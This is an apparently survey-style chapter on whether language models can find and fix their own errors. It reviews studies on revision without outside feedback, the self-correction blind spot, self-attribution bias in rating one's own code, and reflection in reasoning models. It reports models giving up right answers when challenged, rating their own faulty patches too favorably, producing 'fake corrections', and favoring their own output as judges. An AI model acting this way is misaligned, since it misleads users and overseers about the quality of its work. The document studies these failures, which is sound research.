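Revision can fail because the model doesn't find the mistake or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They had Google's PaLM 2 solve five kinds of problem step by step and collected 2,186 solutions. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution for four kinds of problem, and a program did so for the fifth. In one word-sorting problem, a step put "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa" in the right order but left out "hypochlorite".

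Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time, although the annotators had agreed with each other almost perfectly.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake, Tyen and colleagues deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they did the same at a randomly chosen step.

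| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The procedure could turn right answers into wrong ones because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. Going back to the true location of the mistake fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as going back to a random location, so finding mistakes was a bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even then, so the paper's title overstates how well PaLM 2 could correct them.

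The break-even condition applies here too. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, at the rates for shuffled objects, revision would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated revision when the given location of the mistake was sometimes wrong. On most tasks, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones once the location was correct about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 located mistakes correctly less often than that.

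Li also gave models hints about where their errors were, but the models had generated these hints themselves. With the hints, GPT-3.5 fixed 15.5% of its errors instead of 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 12.8% instead of 29.1%. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, though the number of errors DeepSeek fixed rose from five to eight. These results don't contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, because a wrong hint can direct the model to a correct step.

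A model can also fix a mistake without finding it, by solving the problem again. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong answers to be wrong, yet fixed 29% when asked to revise. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong answers to be wrong, but this is weak evidence that it can detect errors, because Li showed the models only wrong answers, and a model that rejects every answer would score 100%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no earlier study in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only the feedback it was prompted to give on its own answers. Revision worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for revision, or on exceptionally suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately.

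### Giving up a right answer when challenged

Users often ask for a revision without any reason to doubt the answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a question with a fixed set of possible answers, a simulated user challenges it, and the model keeps or changes its answer. In 67,640 such conversations, ten models changed their answers 46% of the time and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on average.

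| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| A claimed Ph.D. in linguistics, and doubt | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong." | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

Only the first two challenges are close to intrinsic self-correction. The others contain a claim that the answer is wrong, and giving that claim some weight can be reasonable when the user might know better. But even "Are you sure?" was followed by a drop of about eight points.

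All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random. But a model can have some ability to detect doubtful answers and still lose accuracy by revising them, because most of its first answers may be right. GPT-4's first answers were right 88.4% of the time, and it changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. That made it 2.9 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and it needed to be 7.6 times as likely to break even. With those averages, it would have lost about six percentage points even if every changed wrong answer had become right. The measured loss was 6.4 points.

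### Models from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 conclusion that language models don't improve their answers by revising them without outside feedback no longer holds as a general rule. Some newer models clearly do improve their answers this way when the answers are easy to check. On other reasoning tasks, the reported gains are smaller and less consistent, and some probably have little to do with correcting mistakes.

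In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for improvement. They tested five models on SAT (the general form of 3-SAT), BBEH (a set of hard reasoning problems), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after revision. The Gemini Pro model is Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the other two.

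| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
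| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. In 2024, by contrast, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's own criticism lowered its success on graph coloring, another task with easily checked answers. Across the types of BBEH problem, gains were also larger where two language models rated answers as easier to check.

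A strong model can still gain from revising its answers if it rarely spoils right ones. On the open BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 0.5% of its right ones. The first rate is about 19 times the second, and at the model's accuracy, any ratio above 4.2 gives a net gain. By comparison, GPT-4 spoiled at least 4% of its right answers on GSM8K in 2023.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are much weaker evidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers, it changed more than three-quarters of the right ones to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because 89% of its first answers were wrong. If a question has five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 11% accuracy would improve by replacing its answers with random guesses.

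Haiku revised too readily in the word game Codenames, changing its clue in about 99% of turns and scoring lower than it did without revision. Training doesn't automatically prevent excessive revision. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods with high revision rates still end up less accurate.

Part of the apparent gain from revision can come from how software reads the answers. If a model reaches its length limit before stating a final answer, the grading software marks the question wrong. A revision that only adds the missing answer then looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Where many answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected the score more than changes in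 the answers did. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain.

Forcing models to state a readable answer from reasoning they had already written removed most of the apparent effect of revision. The larger of these models rarely changed a readable answer. Those with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did so more frequently, often for the worse. In a smaller test with two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, revision appeared to add up to 27.5 points, but none of the gain came from questions where the original and revised answers were both readable. Some of the gains that Stav and colleagues measured may also come from revision making unreadable answers readable.

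Results are less encouraging on tasks with many possible answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. The test is a set of trick questions, each with an obvious wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not the obvious 10. Three language models graded the items. Each model being tested then wrote itself advice about each item that failed and tried again.

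The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44% after revision. This was not strictly intrinsic self-correction, because graders had told the model which items had failed. The model revised only those items, so the score could not fall, as with oracle labels. Asking for a replacement without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, which suggests that much of the gain came from having another try. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

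When a second attempt failed, 85% of the time it had the same kind of fault as the first. Weatherhead and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't use their own criticism, but some faults were so common that random failures would have matched 75% of the time. In one case, though, o4-mini noted that it must not copy from the test, picked a riddle that is in the test, and picked the same riddle again on its second attempt.

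Even where revision clearly helps, it may not be the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with single first answers, but not with a vote over an equal number of separate answers. In a 2023 comparison, multi-agent debate did not beat such a vote.

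## Errors in one's own turn and the same errors from someone else

The case for self-checking also assumes that a model checks its own answers as well as it checks anyone else's (premise 3). Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own answers, but this may be because a model's own errors are harder for it to spot, no matter who appears to have made them. A better test keeps the error the same and changes only who appears to have made it.

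### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. The researchers called it snowballing when a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with false claims that it can recognize as false when asked about them separately.

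"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (Zhang et al., 2023) reports tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any reasoning. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to justify its wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

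The new conversation removed the wrong answer that the claim supported, reworded the claim as a question, and moved it from the model's turn to the user's. The researchers also checked only false claims, so a model that tends to answer no would do well. The experiment therefore shows that these models made claims they would reject in another setting, but not which part of the setting mattered.

Mistakes also lead to more mistakes in newer models. Chakrabarti studied long factual answers by Qwen3 models in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026). In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model still made fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74%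 for the smallest model.

This pattern may arise partly because errors cluster around obscure details, but it also appeared when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. Later errors were also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Differences in meaning among a model's samples are a common warning sign of error, but this sign was about 30% weaker for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run.

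### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in the model's turn and in the user's. In one example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already contained "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the same model replied that the answer is 2.

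Tsui measures the difference as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after the error. If a model never recovers from errors in the user's turn, the blind spot counts as zero. On school arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when the error was in the model's own turn, so its blind spot was 32.8%.

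The test has three datasets. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A. The second contains 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third contains 448 mathematics solutions with real mistakes made by language models. The table shows average accuracy for 14 open models without long reasoning.

| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
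|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes in mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied greatly between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off corrected 0.4%. Among commercial models, the average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, so problem difficulty can't explain its failures.

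Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. These words may work partly because they keep the model writing. The model has to reply to a user's message, but its own turn already looks finished once it says "The answer is 3." The datasets contain only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Those mistakes could cancel the benefit for a model that is usually right, as with other kinds of revision.

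Putting an error in the user's turn can also affect how a model responds to it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often fail to object clearly to users' false statements even when they can verify that the statements are false. They object less when the user attributes a statement to a textbook than when the user attributes it to a friend. Accuracy measured with the error in the user's turn may therefore underestimate what a model could detect if asked directly.

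### Training data and the conversational-role direction

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use in post-training. These mostly show polished answers, so they rarely include an assistant making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary post-training datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

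To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Although more than 98% of them were not about mathematics, the blind spot on the three datasets fell by 76.0%. On school arithmetic, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. The blind spot is measured relative to recovery from errors in the user's turn, so a drop in that rate from 65.2% to 55.6% explains part of the fall, but most of it came from better correction of errors in the model's own turn. Reasoning models, which learn from many such corrections, had little or no blind spot on this test.

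Tsui also looked for the difference inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

1. Record the model's activations at the last token of an error in its own turn, and again when the same error is in the user's turn.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the result over many errors. Tsui calls this average the conversational-role direction.
3. While the model processes an error in its own turn, subtract a multiple of this direction from its activations, so that they look more like those for a user's error.

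With a multiple of 3, Llama recovered from 25.8% of the arithmetic errors in its own turn, compared with 1.9% without the change. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The direction came from arithmetic but also raised recovery on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. With a multiple of 5, recovery on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%, and Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own words were a user's message. For Qwen, the effect on the trivial questions was too small to distinguish from that of a random shift, but its blind spot there was already small.

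The experiment shows that the model's representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. Other factors also matter, since adding "Wait" helped both models a great deal but barely moved their activations along this direction.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They ask whether a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows or fades as the model writes. A matrix F combines the effects of all the steps, and its spectral radius ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) indicates whether a disturbance grows when the model applies F repeatedly. They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error in its own turn then never fades. A word such as "Wait" should trigger a correction if its relative effect on the internal state,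 κ, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Their estimates of ρ were 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, which fits the pattern of blind spots. But the theory treats an error in the model's turn as a disturbance of its internal state and an error in the user's turn as ordinary text. Tsui's experiment inserted both errors as ordinary text, so this can't be the difference between them.

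When ρ is 1.31, the right-hand side of the condition for "Wait" is −0.13, so any word would satisfy it. The condition rules words out only when ρ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot to correct. The proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that κ must be above it. So the theory doesn't yet explain the blind spot, even if ρ turns out to be useful for predicting it.

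### Planted errors and a model's own errors

The main objection to Tsui's result is that a model would rarely make the planted errors itself. A model that would never answer 3 to "1 + 1" is able to correct that answer, but it may not be able to correct the mistakes it really makes. Tsui planted errors to separate checks that a model can't do from checks that it doesn't start. As a result, the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often, in ordinary use, models miss errors they could correct.

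Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. The models' accuracy on these errors in their own turn is zero by definition, so the blind-spot formula is not useful here. When Tsui presented the errors as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

The same models recovered from planted errors far more often than from their own. When the error was in the user's turn, Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of the planted arithmetic errors but only 6.4% of its own mathematics errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 65.2% and 9.9%. The models' own errors came from harder problems, but excluding the two most difficult sources raised the recovery rate for these errors to only about 12% for both models.

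Tsui considers the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the errors that these models had the knowledge to catch. But some of these successes may be luck, because a new prompt gives the model another try at the problem. In most of the remaining cases, the model may lack the knowledge it needs or accept the same faulty reasoning again, in which case moving the error to the user's turn wouldn't help. These results come from small models, and larger ones may recognize more of their own errors.

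### Rating one's own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided planted errors by having models judge code they had just written. The models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's tests showed which patches worked. The models gave their ratings in three settings: in a new conversation with the patch in the user's turn, in answer to a follow-up question about a patch in their previous turn, and in the same turn as they wrote the patch.

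Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared in the judge's previous turn and 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn as the rating. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. They call this tendency to rate one's own actions too favorably self-attribution bias. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in this test, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe.

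Ratings in the new conversation were almost perfect, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. The patch's position can't fully explain it either, because AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the judge's own turn contained a patch written by another model. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when the judge and the author were the same model. An evaluation that uses only other models' patches would therefore miss the problem.

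Simply telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect. The researchers asked models to rate the security risk of insecure patches, which the prompt attributed to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Average ratings under the three attributions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

### Position, authorship and style

Of the three possible explanations, position has the clearest evidence. When Tsui moved the same text from the user's turn to the model's, the model corrected errors much less often. But the label on the turn, its place in the conversation and the need for a reply all changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters most.

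In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the label. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and then asked the model for an audit. In other versions, they repeated the claim before the request, labeled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, with 30 problems per combination.

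Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, and the comparison version didn't repeat the claim. But the label mattered even among the versions that did. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the claim 60% of the time when it was attributed to the user, 87% when it was attributed to memory, and 3% when it was attributed to the calculator. A simple split between a model's own statements and everyone else's can't explain these differences. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so relabeling affected whether they pointed out the error more than whether they answered correctly.

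The evidence on stated authorship is mixed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when that choice was replaced with "xx". When they told it that the first answer came from another model, the rates were nearly the same, at 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

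This doesn't necessarily contradict the small effect of stated authorship on code ratings, because Kumaran and colleagues measured whether a model keeps an answer, which may well be right, while Khullar and colleagues measured how a model rates a patch. Gemma's prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to rely less on that model's answer.

Gemma could still reject an obvious error placed in its own turn. When the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. Unlike the models in Tsui's test, Gemma had to answer again. This result supports the idea that models often miss planted errors in their own turn because nothing prompts them to reconsider.

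None of these experiments isolates the effect of style. Khullar and colleagues found that the rating depends on who actually wrote the patch, perhaps because a model recognizes its own style. But patches by different models also differ in content and in the kinds of mistakes they make. To test style alone, researchers could rewrite a model's faulty patch in another style, keep the fault and the position the same, and see whether the rating changes.

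## Whether reasoning models' re-checking changes their answers

Reasoning models often check their work unprompted, but they don't necessarily catch their mistakes. One problem is to find how many ways three different mathematics books and five different English books can be arranged on a shelf if the books on each subject stay together. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) print part of a model's reasoning about this problem in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. The model writes "Wait, let me double-check my reasoning", later works out 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the answer is 1,440, because the two groups of books can stand in two orders, not six.

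### Cutting a trace at its first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often such checks change an answer. They had another language model read each trace line by line and mark every line that states an answer to the question, or comes within one trivial step of it. Everything after the first of these candidate answers counts as reflection. They then compared each candidate with the next one:

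- **Confirmatory reflection** leaves the answer as it was, whether right or wrong.
- **Corrective reflection** replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

The other possible changes are from right to wrong and from one wrong answer to another.

One study tested eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems, using 3,427 traces per model. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected one. Averaged over the five sets, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, while reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

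A high share of confirmatory reflections can make checking look less useful than it is. If a model first answers 12, then gives the correct answer, 15, in each of four reflections, three of those reflections are confirmatory, but the first corrected the mistake. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the first and final answers for four of the models.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Olympiad Bench | Math500 |
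|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 → 70.8 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 92.2 → 97.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.5 → 77.0 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 90.9 → 93.9 |
| Magistral Small | 70.4 → 72.9 | 68.9 → 77.5 | 94.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 |

On Math500, the easiest set, reflection removed two-thirds of the errors of both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, it removed 9% of Qwen3-8B's errors and 3% of DeepSeek-R1's. Some of these gains may be measurement error. Human reviewers judged about 6% of a sample of candidate answers faulty. The gains were also largest on the two sets where answers are often formulas, which software can more easily misread than AIME's whole numbers.

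Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more often on easier problems. Six of the eight gave more candidate answers on Math500 than on AIME; Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 on Math500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. But all eight wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on Math500, where solutions are shorter and take less time to re-check.

Stopping at the first answer saves tokens but loses some accuracy. When a small detector model ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer it detected, token use fell by 30% and accuracy by 3.8 points on average. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5.8 points, twice as much as reflection had added on that benchmark, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model too early.

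### Wrong starts and later solutions

If re-checking rarely changes a model's answer, early mistakes should usually persist to the final answer. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on AIME problems in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's final answers was 40% lower on average. Difficulty could partly explain this drop, since a model is likely to get both the early and final answers wrong on a hard problem. The drop remained when they sorted the problems into three levels of difficulty, but the levels were broad, so problems within a level could still differ in difficulty.

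They also planted errors. They took a correct written solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the model's first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Both models sometimes recovered from the planted error, but Qwen3-8B also often went wrong after a correct start. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, the accuracy of eight open models fell by at most 11.4%, which suggests that the damage depends a lot on the error and the model.

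Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors", in which a few root errors each lead to more), argue that further solutions in the same trace do more harm than good. They compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, excluding cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 79.1% of the remaining cases stayed wrong, 15.5% went from right to wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. Later solutions therefore fixed about 6% of the wrong first ones. The 15.5% is not the chance of losing a right answer, because the total excludes cases that stayed right.

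This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' results, in which the same model gained 2.9 points on the same test. The results may differ because one study compares whole solutions and the other compares answers, and a model can write a faulty second solution but still return to its first answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) supports the more favorable result. In its mathematics tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, the models rarely lost a correct answer by continuing to reason, and the losses were concentrated in a few problems.

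Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal an early error, and sorted the responses into three kinds. In a true correction, the model finds and fixes the error. In a fake correction, it edits the text but continues with the same faulty logic. In the third kind, it refuses to correct anything.

| Response to the signal | First solution | Later solutions |
|---|---|---|
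| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

These figures measure how the model responds to a hint, not how often it corrects itself unprompted. Distance may also explain part of the difference, since the error is further back by the time the model reaches a later solution. Still, the fake corrections are a good reason not to count a phrase like "I made a mistake" as a correction.

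### Checks before the first answer

Cutting a trace at its first candidate answer misses any mistake the model fixed before that point. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four reasoning models, and separated rechecks, which go over an existing result, from rethinks, which change the approach. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error. At those rates, a trace with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections on average, and the model might make all of them before its first candidate answer.

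*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives more direct evidence that such corrections help. When a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps also contributed to a correct final answer more often than the originals did (20% versus 5%). A first answer can therefore already benefit from checking, so the small gain after it underestimates the benefit of checking over the whole trace.

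Counts of this kind depend on the model that does the labeling. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compared a small judge model's labels for 60 sentences with the labels human annotators agreed on. The judge's labels implied that revisions fell from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% during training. The human labels implied a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%, though the second figure is very uncertain with so few sentences.

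### Asking for a deeper check

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ do after giving an answer. Checking turned only five of R1's wrong answers into right ones, and all five were formatting changes. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning, and the models rarely analyzed why an attempt had failed, so they might correct more of their mistakes if they checked differently.

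The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and added instructions and examples that led the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done instead, and adjust its strategy. With these additions, the model corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

But the intervention was applied only to wrong answers, so it couldn't make right ones wrong, and the researchers didn't compare it with letting the model try again. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) reports an experiment that included this comparison and interrupted traces when the model's confidence was low, without using the true answer. With a prompt to reflect, 65.8% of the interrupted traces ended in a right answer, compared with 35.4% when the model only rewrote its last sentence and continued. A second try therefore explains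 part of the benefit of reflection, but probably not all of it.

Whether reconsidering helps also seems to depend on when the model does it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analyzed more than a million traces and found that spontaneous changes of approach were rare and seldom improved accuracy. But triggering a change when the model was highly uncertain reliably improved accuracy.

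### Whether the written check decides the answer

A model's answer may be fixed before it writes the check. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice from its activations partway through a trace. On MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice almost from the start. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned.

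Even so, some of the checks reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from beginning to end. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. In one of the less certain traces, R1 first favored an answer that fits Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point. In general, though, the researchers did not find that written reconsiderations consistently came before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

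Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report that in 314 cases the model's internal answer never changed during steps they call confabulated. This is weak evidence, because they define those steps as ones where their measure of the internal answer barely changes. In a better test, they replaced the text of such steps, and final accuracy stayed essentially the same.

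Researchers can also test when a model has settled on an answer by interrupting its reasoning and asking for one, but this can understate or exaggerate the value of the later reasoning. *VERS* (2026) counts an answer as settled once the model gives it four times in a row when interrupted. Returning that answer was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model finish. Ending the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write a normal response lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. Most of the apparent benefit of further reasoning therefore came from how the researchers extracted the answer.

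### Models released in 2026

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a paper they later extended to 2026 models, tested whether individual steps affect the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

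score = (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|) / 2

The second measurement matters for checks because a check that confirms correct work may not change the answer, even if the model would have relied on that check had the work been wrong.

Steps that scored 0.005 or less counted as decorative. On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In some cases, the model followed an error in the altered steps even though its check was correct. Shifting the model's activations toward those typical of influential steps corrected at best about 51% of these cases.

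Newer models still improve on their first answers. *AhaPro* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6, on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. Every model's final answers were more accurate than the first answers in the same reasoning traces. But models also noticed conflicts in their reasoning without revising it, and sometimes found a better idea and then dropped it. Re-checking may work unusually well on rebus puzzles, because a wrong reading often leaves part of the puzzle unexplained.

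## Favoring one's own output when grading

Developers often have one model grade answers from several models, including its own. A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Three other things can look the same in a table of results:

- **The judge is right.** A strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives, and a fair judge would pick them too.
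- **The judge likes familiar text.** A model that writes short lists and rates short lists highly will rate its own answers highly, but also anyone else's short lists.
- **The judge is lenient toward its own turn.** This is the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated code they had just written. Studies of grading mostly avoid it by presenting every answer in a new prompt.

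### A judge that picks itself 80% of the time

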